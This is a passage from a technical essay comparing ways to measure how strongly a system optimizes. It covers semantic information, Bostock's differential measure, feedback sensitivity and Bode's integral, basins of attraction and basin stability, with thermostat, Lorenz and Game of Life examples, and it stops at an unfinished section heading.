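In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to keep existing. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and calculate how this affects the system's continued existence. For example, if birds that had stored food were moved to random parts of the forest, more of them would starve over a year, whereas swapping rocks between fields would make almost no difference to how many crumble.

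They measure how well a system maintains itself by its viability, which they define as minus its entropy after a chosen time τ:

viability = −H(X_τ)

They argue for using entropy because very few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is alive. If a system has high entropy, its probability is spread over a vast number of states, so little of it can fall within such a small set. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival, but not sufficient.

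Let p(x,y) be the joint distribution of the system and its environment at the start. Full scrambling replaces it with p(x)·p(y), the same kind of cut as in do-divergence, but here the score depends on what happens to the system itself:

value of information = H(X_τ) with scrambling − H(X_τ) without scrambling

Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places holds food. If it eats, it stays in one living state, and if it starves, it decays into one of 1,024 equally likely dead states. With its information intact, it always eats and has an entropy of 0 bits. If the information is scrambled, it starves half the time and has an entropy of 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, so the information is worth 6 bits. An animal that always used the same information to avoid the food would have an entropy of 10 bits, so its information would be worth −4 bits.

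The value doesn't measure how much of the information mattered. To measure this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert blur the system's information by making some states of the environment indistinguishable to it. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that such blurring can leave without changing viability. An animal that also knows 1,000 irrelevant bits still has only 1 bit of semantic information. The animal that avoids its food also has 1 bit, because the amount includes harmful information.

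The main example is an agent that starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one holds food, which is 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from the middle location or either one next to it without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or within reach, which takes 1.37 bits. The value of the information is about 22.1 bits.

Later work applies the approach to information that a system gathers over time. *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) models a forager that uses a sensor to find food, and defines viability as the forager's expected lifetime. The review *The Physics of Life* (2025) highlights a plateau in that model, where some of the correlations between the forager and its environment do not affect its survival. It also describes proposals for studying semantic information in a chemical flow reactor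 and in synthetic cells.

### Survival as a preference

A measure that counts staying alive as success seems to have a preference built in. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that, unlike most utility functions, it applies to any physical system, and that an agent almost always must keep existing to achieve anything else over time. They also hope it may be possible to derive viability from a system's dynamics. The forager study goes further and calls viability endogenous, meaning it comes from the system itself.

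The concession seems more accurate. Minus entropy ranks distributions from scattered to concentrated, and it is still a ranking even if the same one is applied to everything. That ranking is wrong for a guided missile, which blows itself to pieces when it hits its target but may land intact if it misses. By this measure, the missile's information about its target could have negative value.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of survival. In the animal example, having about a million dead states instead of 1,024 would raise the value of the information from 6 bits to about 11, even though the animal would starve no more often. If there were only one dead state, an animal that always starved would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that always ate. This matters little for animals, because corpses decay in many ways, but a computer that always crashes to the same blank screen also has an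 entropy of 0. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its viability while becoming something else.

One option is to replace entropy with the probability of staying in a set of viable states, but then someone has to specify the set. Another is to use KL divergence from thermal equilibrium, but a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings may have no such equilibrium. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses channel capacity as its measure of viability, although what matters in that setting is whether a drug works. Because there are so many candidate measures, an observer has much the same freedom in choosing one as in choosing a preference ordering.

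The measure also needs a model of how the system and its environment change together, a boundary between them, a starting distribution and the time τ. The choice of τ matters because a bird that could find its stored food and one that couldn't would probably both still be alive after an hour. To make some of these choices less subjective, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the most semantic information. This search might also help detect agents automatically. But a score from the most favourable starting distribution measures the system in the conditions that suit it best, which may not be its actual conditions.

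*Causal Leverage Density* (2024) argues that viability is too specific, and compares the whole course of events with and without scrambling. This removes the preference for survival, but a bird that finds food because of its memories can then score the same as one that starves because of them.

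## How far a controller cancels a small disturbance

In 2022 and 2023, J. Bostock developed a measure on the online forum LessWrong based on how a small disturbance would change a single course of events. KL divergence, entropy reduction and empowerment all compare probability distributions instead.

Suppose sunlight warms a room by 1 degree. The thermostat turns the heating down, and an hour later the room is only 0.1 degrees warmer than it would have been without the sun. If the heating had run as it would have on a cloudy day, the room would still be 1 degree warmer. The thermostat has cut the disturbance to a tenth, so it scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

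### A ratio of two derivatives

Bostock describes the world as a causal network, a set of numerical variables with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The user of the measure chooses a past variable p, a future variable f and a part A of the network to treat as the optimizer. Bostock's summary of the work, *mathematically defined optimization captures a lot of useful* (2023), gives the formula

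strength of A = −log₂ [ (∂f/∂p with A free to respond) ÷ (∂f/∂p with A fixed) ]

Each derivative is the change in f per unit of a tiny change in p. Fixing A means that A does exactly what it would have done without the change in p. The score is positive if A's response shrinks the effect of that change on f, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it magnifies the effect.

This requires no preference ordering, because the formula doesn't depend on whether 25 degrees is better than 15. It requires no probabilities either, since the model determines what happens in each case. Switching f from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both derivatives by 1.8, so the units cancel. But someone has to supply a causal model good enough to give both derivatives, draw a boundary around A, and pick p and f.

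Fixing A also avoids some of the trouble with defaults. Nobody has to guess what an absent player would have typed, because the player's original key presses are on record. And when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl by itself, an idle device nearby scores zero even though the marble's entropy falls, because the bowl shrinks the effect of a nudge equally whether or not A is fixed.

### Thermostats and the Lorenz system

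Bostock first tested a thermostat in a room that started at 35 degrees, with a target of 25. At each step, the thermostat changed the temperature by 1% of the gap it last measured. Nudging the starting temperature and reading the result after 1,000 steps gave a score of about 14.6 bits. Raising the response from 1% to 2% doubled the score. Changing the size of the nudge or adding a large sinusoidal variation to the temperature did not affect the score, because the equations are linear and such variations affect both derivatives equally.

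The score depends heavily on when someone reads the thermometer. After 500 steps it is only 7.3 bits, so a rate of about 0.015 bits per step describes this thermostat better than any total. A more aggressive thermostat, which corrects half of the last measured gap at each step, scores 1 bit after two steps. After three steps, the effect of the nudge is exactly zero, so the score is infinite. After four steps, the thermostat has overcorrected, so the ratio is negative and has no real logarithm. Ignoring the sign gives 2 bits.

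Bostock then limited the heating and cooling to 1 degree per unit of time, a rate that drops only when the room is within 1 degree of the target. A room that starts at 40 degrees cools to 30 in ten units of time, yet the thermostat scores zero, because it runs at full power throughout and a room that started 0.01 degrees warmer would also end 0.01 degrees warmer. Only rooms that start between roughly 14 and 36 degrees get close enough to the target in time for the thermostat to get a nonzero score.

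Bostock integrated the fraction of a small nudge that the thermostat removes over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees, and got 19.96 degrees. This makes sense, because rooms that start up to 40 degrees apart end up at most about 20 degrees apart. Halving the thermostat's power halved the total to 9.98, while halving the zone in which it eases off barely changed the total. Bostock later used this integral to measure an optimizer's power. It seems reasonable for a thermostat, but it depends on the chosen range of starting temperatures and counts every degree equally, much like a uniform default.

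The Lorenz system was a harder test. It has three linked equations for variables a, b and c, which either settle down or behave chaotically, depending on one setting. At a setting where all three variables settle to zero, Bostock treated a as the optimizer and nudged the starting value of b. The scores were negative because, near zero, a rise in b raises a, which in turn slows b's decay. After five units of time, 37% of the nudge to b remains if a is free to respond, but only 0.7% remains if a is fixed, which gives a score of −5.8 bits. Bostock regarded the negative scores as a strength of the measure, because a system can settle without its parts optimizing each other. Nudging c caused a different problem, since the effect when a was free to respond and the effect when it was fixed briefly had opposite signs.

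At the chaotic setting, the scores fluctuated wildly from one moment to the next and tended to be negative. Shrinking the nudge from a hundred-thousandth to a ten-millionth left the results mostly unchanged, which suggests that the measure is well defined even there. But a score that varies this much is of little use for comparing optimizers.

### Links to information and utility

If A doesn't depend on p, the two derivatives are equal and the score is zero. A nonzero score therefore shows that A's behaviour carries some information about p. It does not measure how many bits; the theorems on blind and sighted policies provide that.

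In *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* (2024), Bostock tried to bring the measure closer to information theory. An agent that cancels 80% of any disturbance leaves a fifth of it, which gives a score of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the disturbance varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, the entropy of the result is 2.68 bits lower than it would be if the agent responded to an unrelated disturbance drawn from the same curve. This difference is too high as a score because the misdirected responses add variation of their own. Measuring the entropy with the response held fixed, then averaging over responses, gives 2.32 bits again. Bostock was unsure whether the extension was valid in general, and it doesn't cover an agent that observes and acts repeatedly, as a thermostat does.

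The 2023 summary also suggests that the score resembles the second derivative of a utility function, as long as the optimizer's power and knowledge stay roughly the same. For example, suppose a system climbs a utility curve at a speed proportional to the slope. Near a peak, a nudged system drifts back, and a sharper peak makes it return faster. On a straight slope, the nudged and original systems climb at the same speed, so the nudge persists and the score is zero. The score therefore reflects how sharply the utility curve bends, but not how high it is or in which direction utility increases.

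Bostock then proposed that a high score tends to mean things are going well for the optimizer, and that designers might use this to make AI systems safer. The overheated room fits this pattern, but a thermostat that ignores deviations of less than half a degree or so, as many household ones do, scores zero in a room at exactly the right temperature. The measure is also local "over world histories," in Bostock's words. A score at 310 kelvin doesn't depend on what would happen at 315, so finding out how a system handles a large disturbance requires other tests.

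Negative scores may reveal more about goals than positive ones. *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* (2023) separates past variables whose influence the optimizer erases from those whose influence it amplifies. A thermostat erases the influence of the room's starting temperature and amplifies that of its dial setting. Turning the dial does nothing if the thermostat is held fixed, but changes the temperature of the whole room if the thermostat is free to respond, so the dial's score is minus infinity.

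A reader objected that knowing what a system responds to doesn't reveal what it wants. Both teams in a soccer match respond to the ball, but they want it to go to different places. Bostock replied that the players erase the influence of the ball's present position by forcing it towards a goal, and amplify the influence of the position of the opponents' goal. This is a good answer for soccer, but someone still has to work out what the team does with the goal's position, since a goalkeeper responds to a goal's position too.

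How to choose A is also unsettled. Bostock suggested starting with A as a very large part of the network, then removing variables one at a time and keeping those whose removal greatly reduces what A controls, but warned that this might not always work. Bostock hoped to apply the measure to neural networks, whose activations form a causal network, and later tried it on a transformer.

### The sensitivity function

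Control engineers have long used the same ratio. In a feedback loop, a controller measures a system's output and acts to correct it. Let L be the loop gain, which is how many times larger a signal is after one trip around the loop. If a disturbance d would move the output by d without feedback, the output y with feedback satisfies y = d − L·y, so

y/d = 1/(1 + L)

This ratio is the sensitivity function, S. A loop gain of 9 cuts the disturbance to a tenth of its size, again a reduction of 3.3 bits. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, obtain S by comparing the output with feedback to the output with the controller switched off, under identical disturbances. Bostock instead holds the controller's actions fixed, but in a linear system both comparisons give the same ratio because the effects of the actions and the disturbance add.

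L usually depends on how quickly the disturbance changes, since heaters and sensors take time to respond. Engineers therefore calculate S for a steady wave at each frequency and use its magnitude |S|, which also handles negative and complex ratios. The table shows the score, −log₂|S|, for two thermostats whose gain is 9 for constant disturbances. One thermostat's corrections take effect gradually, with a lag of an hour. The other has a second one-hour lag, perhaps because its sensor is slow to warm up.

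| Disturbance | One lag | Two lags |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| One cycle every 6.3 hours | 2.83 bits | 2.20 bits |
| One cycle every 3.1 hours | 2.19 bits | 0.53 bits |
| One cycle every 1.8 hours | 1.55 bits | −0.85 bits |
| One cycle every 38 minutes | 0.49 bits | −0.13 bits |

The thermostat with two lags makes fairly rapid disturbances worse. By the time its correction takes effect, the disturbance has often reversed, so the thermostat heats a room that is already warming. When the disturbance repeats every 1.8 hours, the thermostat makes the temperature swings 80% larger.

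### Bode's integral

In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode proved that most feedback loops face a trade-off of this kind. As Åström and Murray state the theorem, if L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies ω, then

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π Σ pₖ

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The pₖ are the unstable poles of the loop, which in simple cases are the rates at which deviations would grow if nothing controlled them. If there are none, the integral is zero, and any suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place makes the surface rise elsewhere.

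The theorem also assumes that the loop is stable with the feedback running and that L is a ratio of polynomials. Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 16*, covers the borderline case where L falls off exactly as fast as 1/ω and the integral can be negative. The thermostat with one lag is an example, so it can suppress disturbances at every frequency. Such loops are rare in practice, and Chen, in *principles of feedback design*, notes that the gain of mechanical systems usually falls off faster. For instance, a motor that turns a force into a change of position responds very little to rapid signals. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (2022) shows that controllers based on fractional calculus, for which L is not a ratio of polynomials, can also reduce the integral.

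*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains that a limit on the controller's speed can force a large peak in S. A designer could in principle spread the amplification so thinly over ever higher frequencies that it hardly mattered, but the paper explains that this takes an impractically fast controller. In a companion paper with the same main title, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive a similar constraint for systems that run in discrete steps.

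The version of Bostock's first thermostat that corrects half of the gap amplifies some disturbances. If a disturbance repeats every four steps, the thermostat increases it by 26%, a score of −0.34 bits. Bostock's test with a sinusoidal temperature could not have revealed this, because the sinusoid was present in every run and the nudge was a single change to the starting temperature.

The trade-off has a counterpart in information theory. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* reviews research that found feedback generally cannot lower a system's entropy rate, the average uncertainty about each new reading given all the earlier ones. A thermostat can keep temperatures in a narrower range, but each new shock reaches the room before the thermostat can respond.

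When a system is unstable, a controller that suppresses some disturbances has to amplify others more. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that small deviations in pitch would have grown about 400-fold every second without control. Åström and Murray retell an analysis by the engineer Gunter Stein, who assumed that the controller had to suppress slow disturbances and that its actuators could not respond to very fast ones. Even the best possible controller would then amplify disturbances in between, such as gusts of wind, by a factor of about 1.75. It would score −0.81 bits on those disturbances, although the plane could not fly without a controller. By Bostock's measure, a controller that merely stopped a small deviation in pitch from growing would score almost 9 bits after one second.

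### Why one number is not enough

A controller's score, summed over all frequencies, is zero for any stable system that meets Bode's conditions, however good or bad the controller is. A meaningful summary therefore has to weight the frequencies. Åström and Murray suggest recording a typical output without feedback and calculating how the sensitivity function would change it, which in effect weights the frequencies by the disturbances that actually occur. This is sensible engineering, but it brings back a distribution, which Bostock's formula did not need. Weighting the frequencies by how much they matter to someone would bring back preferences.

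Even the whole sensitivity function, S, can be misleading. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, the controller mathematically cancels an unstable part of the system and S looks excellent at every frequency, but the instability remains. A small disturbance that enters before the unstable part, rather than at the output, can make the output grow without limit. Bostock's score would not reveal the problem either. After a brief disturbance at that point, the deviation grows without limit whether the controller responds or its actions are fixed. The response only reduces the deviation by a factor that soon becomes constant, so the score settles at a positive number.

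The more basic limitation is that cancelling disturbances is only one kind of steering. Åström and Murray also describe a car that changes lanes by following a steering plan calculated in advance. If the car follows the plan without measuring its position, it scores zero because its steering doesn't respond to a small sideways push, even though it moves to the lane its driver chose. A car that corrects every push but never leaves its lane gets a high score. Åström and Murray treat following a plan and correcting disturbances as separate design problems, and a single controller can do both well.

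Some goals require amplifying small changes. Suppose an investor doubles her starting money over ten years. With an extra dollar at the start, she ends up with two dollars more. If her trades were held fixed, the extra dollar would stay uninvested and she would end up with only one dollar more. Her score is therefore −1 bit, and a better investor would score even lower.

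## Robustness to perturbation and the size of the basin of attraction

A controller can cancel every tiny disturbance and still fail after a large one. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization in terms of recovery from disturbances of any size. An optimizing system tends to move from any configuration in a broad set (the basin of attraction) to one in a much smaller set (the target set), and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way.

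Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly moves x downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The program stops when the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, the next step starts from 5, and x moves back towards 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Similarly, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house overnight, the builders put up another one the next day.

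With the step size in Flint's code, the basin of attraction is much smaller than the full range of numbers x can hold, which is what he took it to be. If someone overwrites x with −1, the program settles on −√2. If x is 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If x is above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last, and x never settles.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

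Robustness is one of three quantities Flint uses to describe optimizing systems. It is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone alters critical code in its memory.

Duality is how far one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual. A tree is not, although it grows towards full size from a seed and can regrow from a stump. Its DNA is hard to single out as the optimizer, because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and each cell depends on the rest of the tree.

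A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. Trees are in between, since growing leaves of a new shape would take the same genetic change in every cell of the tree.

Most of the earlier measures require a line between the optimizer and its environment, because they remove the optimizer or change its actions. Flint's approach only requires letting the whole system run, so we can find out whether the system divides this way instead of assuming it does. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver counts as an optimizer of that person's income, which would fall without it. Flint replied that such questions need not have answers, any more than we can say whether a planet or its star is "doing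 the orbiting". Flint's approach avoids having to separate the optimizer from its environment, but someone still has to decide where the whole system ends.

### The ratio of basin to target

Flint gave no formula for strength, and several readers asked how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. The simplest way to turn the comparison into a number is

strength = log₂(size of the basin ÷ size of the target set)

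Suppose a valley has 16 positions that slope down to position 1, and a barrier may or may not stand between positions 8 and 9. That makes 32 configurations. A ball reaches the bottom from all 16 positions without the barrier, but only from the lower eight with it, so the basin contains 24 configurations. Two of them have the ball at the bottom, one with the barrier and one without. The score is log₂(24/2), or 3.58 bits.

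Adding a robot that lifts the ball over the barrier expands the basin to 32 configurations and raises the score to 4 bits. This agrees with Flint, who used the same pair of examples to argue that optimization comes in degrees. The ball alone is robust to changes in its position and speed, and adding a capable robot makes the system robust to obstacles that gravity would not overcome as well.

A satellite scores zero because it stays in whatever orbit it is pushed into, so a broad set of orbits never shrinks to a narrower one. Flint therefore says a satellite is not an optimizing system, but elsewhere in the same essay he gives one as an example of a system that stably loops through its target set. The first claim fits his definition better, since a disturbed satellite doesn't return to its old orbit.

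The hardest test was the bottle cap in Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, a counterexample to definitions that count something as an optimizer if the world scores higher on some goal with it than without it. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but nobody would call it an optimizer. KL divergence from a default without the cap has the same problem. If each water molecule would otherwise be equally likely to be anywhere in a space 1,000 times the size of the bottle, the cap scores about 10 bits per molecule. The basin ratio gives 0 bits because the basin and the target set are the same. Water that starts inside stays inside, and water outside does not come back.

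In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described the opposite failure, in which an optimizer makes no difference to the result. For instance, if a spare thermostat would take over whenever the main one failed, removing the main one would leave the room just as warm. Flint's account handles this well because the two thermostats belong to one system and the spare makes it more robust.

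The measure that gives a bottle cap a score of zero also seems to give zero to some capable optimizers. One of Flint's readers imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a certain position and does not care about it once someone has disturbed it. However cleverly the AI guards the board, its basin seems to equal its target set, as the bottle cap's does. Including the surroundings in the configuration probably solves this, because the AI then turns many situations in which someone is about to knock over the pieces into ones in which the pieces are safe. But the score then depends on which threats the analyst lists.

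The ratio depends on what counts as a configuration. Another reader pointed out that one can add dummy variables that the system always resets to zero. Each two-valued variable doubles the size of the basin without changing the size of the target set, which adds 1 bit. A program that only sets a 64-bit variable to zero scores 64 bits.

The ratio also implicitly assumes a default distribution. A configuration chosen uniformly at random from the valley ball's basin has a 2/24 chance of being in the target set, and −log₂(2/24) is the same 3.58 bits. This is Yudkowsky's formula with a uniform default over the basin and all the target configurations tied for best.

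### Basin stability

Physicists who study power grids and ecosystems use a different number. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring how stable a state is by the share of random disturbances from which the system returns to it:

basin stability = volume of the basin inside Q ÷ volume of Q

Basin stability is the share of states in Q, a region of disturbed states that the experimenter chooses, from which the system returns to the attractor. To estimate it, the experimenter draws starting points from Q at random, runs the system from each and counts how often it returns. If it returns in 350 out of 500 runs, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The error doesn't depend on the number of variables, so the method works even for large systems whose basins nobody could map.

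Their model of the Amazon shows what measures based on tiny disturbances miss. Let C be the share of land under forest. Trees spread and die, but below a critical level of cover there is too little rain for new growth:

rate of change of C = r(1 − C)C − xC above the critical level, and −xC below it

With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 80% cover, and it recovers from a small loss at the same rate wherever the critical level is. If disturbances are equally likely to leave the cover anywhere between 0 and 100%, basin stability is 80% when the critical level is 20% cover, but only 30% when a drier climate has raised the critical level to 70%. Measuring the recovery rate after a small loss would therefore not detect that the forest is in far more danger in the drier climate.

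The two approaches can rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 linked oscillators that can fall into step. As the wiring became more random, the networks looked better at staying in step by the standard measure for small disturbances, but their basin stability fell roughly exponentially.

Changing Q can change the score drastically, as the square-root program shows. The table gives the share of overwritten values from which Flint's code still finds √2.

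| Values written over the estimate | Share that recovers |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Evenly spread from −10 to 10 | 50% |
| Evenly spread from −100 to 100 | 11% |
| Every number a standard 64-bit variable can hold, equally likely | Under 1% |

The last figure is so low because computers space these numbers unevenly, and most of them are either tiny or very large. The program stops immediately at tiny values, where the slope is almost zero, and diverges at very large ones.

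The choice of disturbances also determines whether the robot in the valley helps. If disturbances affect only the ball and the barrier, with all 32 configurations equally likely, basin stability is 75% for the ball alone and 100% with the robot. Suppose one bit of the robot's memory holds its goal, and flipping that bit makes the robot carry the ball to the top. If disturbances flip the bit half the time, the robot succeeds only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for the ball alone. If they flip it once in a thousand times, the robot succeeds 99.9% of the time. Flint observed that adding a robot creates many new ways to break the system with a microscopic change, and how much this matters depends on how likely such changes are.

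Menck and colleagues tried another Q for their oscillators and found no qualitative difference, so the choice of Q may not always matter. They also suggested combining basin stability with a non-uniform distribution of disturbances. *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015) does this by defining basin stability as an integral over the basin, weighted by a probability density for disturbances. That density works much like a default distribution, except that it describes what might happen to the system rather than what would happen without the system.

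*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) proposes measuring the smallest disturbance that pushes the system out of its basin, which requires no probabilities. Once the square-root program has reached √2, this threshold is about 1.41, the distance down to 0, although the program would tolerate an increase ten times as large. But the threshold requires a common scale for different kinds of disturbance, and there is no obvious way to compare moving a ball by a centimetre with flipping a bit.

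Basin stability also does not account for how narrow the target set is. If the target is a whole tray with a high rim, a marble stays in it after almost any knock, which gives a share near 100% without any steering. The share therefore measures reliability, and measuring steering also requires the ratio of basin to target. Basin stability also counts a return equally whether it takes a day or a millennium. In *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016) adapted the measure to account for what happens on the way back, and analysed a model of the Earth's carbon cycle with a version that depends on return time.

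### Glider guns and eaters

Conway's Game of Life is convenient for testing these ideas because every disturbance is a change to some cells on a grid, each of which is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders.

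Altair proposed measuring the robustness of a glider gun by flipping one cell on the board, running the game for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders, then repeating this for each of the other cells. A histogram would show how many flips led to the loss of a given number of gliders. He expected most flips either to make no difference or to destroy the gun, and few to have a moderate effect, but he had not run the experiment.

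The count of gliders is already a preference ordering. The histogram also depends on the size of the board, because flipping a cell far from the gun creates a lone live cell that dies at the next step. If 200 flips would ruin the gun, they are 2% of all flips on a 100-by-100 board but 0.02% on a 1,000-by-1,000 board. Altair himself concluded that a robustness measure should use a probability distribution over possible states, since we ask about robustness because we are uncertain about what might happen.

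He also proposed using the same experiment to find roughly where the optimizer is, by seeing which cells' flips ruin the result. This would give a way to test for Flint's duality. The method needs care, because a flip in an empty area might create a moving pattern that later hits the gun, and we would not want to count that empty area as part of the gun. Some optimizers also have no particular location. Life on Earth, for example, would eventually grow back over any square mile that someone cleared.

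*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) defines robustness more generally. A pattern's context is the rest of the board. A pattern is robust for a target set P within a set of contexts C if the board reaches P from every context in C. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. The definition also covers disturbances that arrive later, because a context can contain a glider heading for the pattern.

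Their examples correspond to Flint's. A block of four live cells, like a bottle cap, stays where it is. A glider, like a satellite, does not return to its course after a collision. An eater is a pattern that destroys gliders that run into it and survives. Boards with different numbers of approaching gliders therefore all end up containing only the eater, much as a ball in a valley ends up at the bottom. The ball with a robot corresponds to a hypothetical eater that moves around looking for things to eat.

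Krakovna and Kumar illustrate retargetability with a glider gun that can be rotated to fire into any of the four quarters of the board. A pattern is more retargetable when a small change can select more targets and the altered pattern still works in more contexts. They suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness. If a small change can redirect a system, that change will happen by accident in some contexts, and the system will then miss its original target.

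Krakovna and Kumar wanted to say that a pattern optimizes more strongly if C is larger and P is smaller, but they left "size" undefined. They considered counting the boards in each set, counting live cells, and measuring the length of the shortest description, but found none of these convincing. A reader suggested treating all boards as equally likely and taking the logarithm of their number. This is simple, but it again defaults to a uniform distribution, under which about half the cells on a typical board are alive, whereas eaters operate on nearly empty boards with a few gliders.

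### Who chooses the target

None of this requires ranking the configurations in the target set, but someone still has to choose which ones belong in it. If the set is broad enough, anything counts as an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar point out that if the target set is all boards containing a given pattern, that pattern reaches it immediately in every context. They first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because stray groups of cells too small to survive die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example after realising that every finite pattern survives such additions to its empty areas.

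Some goals also have no natural target set. Flint accepts that someone trying to make money has no final bank balance to reach, only higher ones. A reader gave the similar example of travelling as fast as possible, and argued for using a utility function instead of a target set. An analyst could count every balance of a million dollars or more as a target, but that is a preference ordering with two ranks, and it treats two million dollars as no better than one million.

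The alternative is to define the target by the system's dynamics. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a small set of states toward which all nearby states evolve, and a reviewer of Flint's essay objected that his definition amounts to little more than this. The reviewer added that "despite perturbations" is redundant, since a system that is still in its basin of attraction after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. That seems right as long as the configuration includes everything that a perturbation could change, in which case robustness and the size of the basin are the same thing.

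Defining optimization by attractors removes the need for a human to name the goal, but it still requires choosing a topology, a notion of which states are close to which, as Altair notes in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*. The definition also includes many processes that few people would call optimization. The reviewer listed pandemics and runaway global warming, and argued that learning sets dangerous AI apart, since an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

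In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers, if boring ones, and says that the more interesting optimizers are agents. It does not regard the freedom to pick a goal after the fact as a serious challenge, though it says a good definition should deal with it. Accepting simple attractors is reasonable in a measure of strength, since a pandemic pushes the world strongly in one direction whether or not it learns. But if simple attractors count as optimizers, a high score alone cannot identify an agent.

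### Closed systems have no attractors

The second difficulty is that the microscopic laws of motion are reversible, so two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. If a system starts in one of 16 states, it must have 16 possible states at every later time. For continuous variables, Liouville's theorem implies that a set of states may change shape as it evolves, but its volume in the space of positions and momenta stays the same. If we track every variable, a large basin can therefore never shrink into a small target set, and the ratio of basin size to target size is always 1, or 0 bits.

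A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley because friction passes its energy to the air and the ground. If the ball can start in any of 16 positions and always ends in the same one, the surroundings must end in a different state for each starting position. The measured optimization is therefore 4 bits if we track only the ball, but zero if we also track the air and the ground.

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) lists the ways an agent can narrow down part of the world without breaking this rule. It can release heat into the environment. It can store a record of the original state in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does when it sorts molecules. Or it can use information it already has. Suppose the device that turns tossed coins to heads already has a record of how a coin landed. After the device acts, the coin is certain to be heads, but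 the record still has 1 bit of entropy, so the total entropy of the coin and the memory stays at 1 bit.

The choice of variables can also make a system look like an optimizer. One of Flint's readers asked about a metal bar that is hotter at one end. If we track the temperature along the bar, a huge variety of starting conditions lead to one uniform temperature. But if we track the molecules instead, the uniform state includes by far the most arrangements, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin.

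The problem is easy to miss in Game of Life experiments because the game's rules are not reversible, and many different boards can lead to an empty one. For this reason, *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, 2022) recommended games with reversible rules. On a finite board, such a game must eventually return to its starting position. If it passes through 1,024 states before repeating and four of them are in the target set, it spends 4/1,024 of its time there in the long run. The system may move steadily toward the target set for several hundred steps, but it always leaves after reaching it.

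Flint anticipated the objection. A tree in a sealed chamber will grow, but eventually its energy source runs out, everything decays, and only gas remains. He proposed either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit, so that a system counts as optimizing if it tends towards its target set up to time T. He did not think the problem very serious, since engineers say a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will eventually break down.

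Another reader was not satisfied and gave the example of fungal spores growing into a mushroom in a closed box of soil. No light comes in, and the number of possible microscopic arrangements rises as the mushroom grows, so the target set is not smaller than the basin even before T. Tracking only the features we care about, such as whether there is a mushroom, helps here, but a time limit does not.

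Dovetail's reply concerns ergodic systems, which in the long run spend time in each region of their state space in proportion to its volume. Strict optimization may be impossible in such systems, but we plainly see something like it in physical systems whose laws are often ergodic. Dovetail concludes that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path. This is probably the best answer available, but it makes the score depend on which variables we track and over what period. For example, over 50 years the same tree can score highly if we track its size but zero if we track every atom in the chamber.

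## Inferring the goal from behaviour

Attractors are one way to infer a goal from the system itself. A more general way is to look for the preference ordering that best explains its behaviour. We can then measure how strongly the system optimizes for that ordering.

Inferring the goal from behaviour is difficult because an ordering that puts only the final state at the top always fits perfectly, just as the marble could score 4 bits in any slot. In a continuous system the score would be infinite, because any exact state has a default probability of zero.

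### Twenty heads in a row

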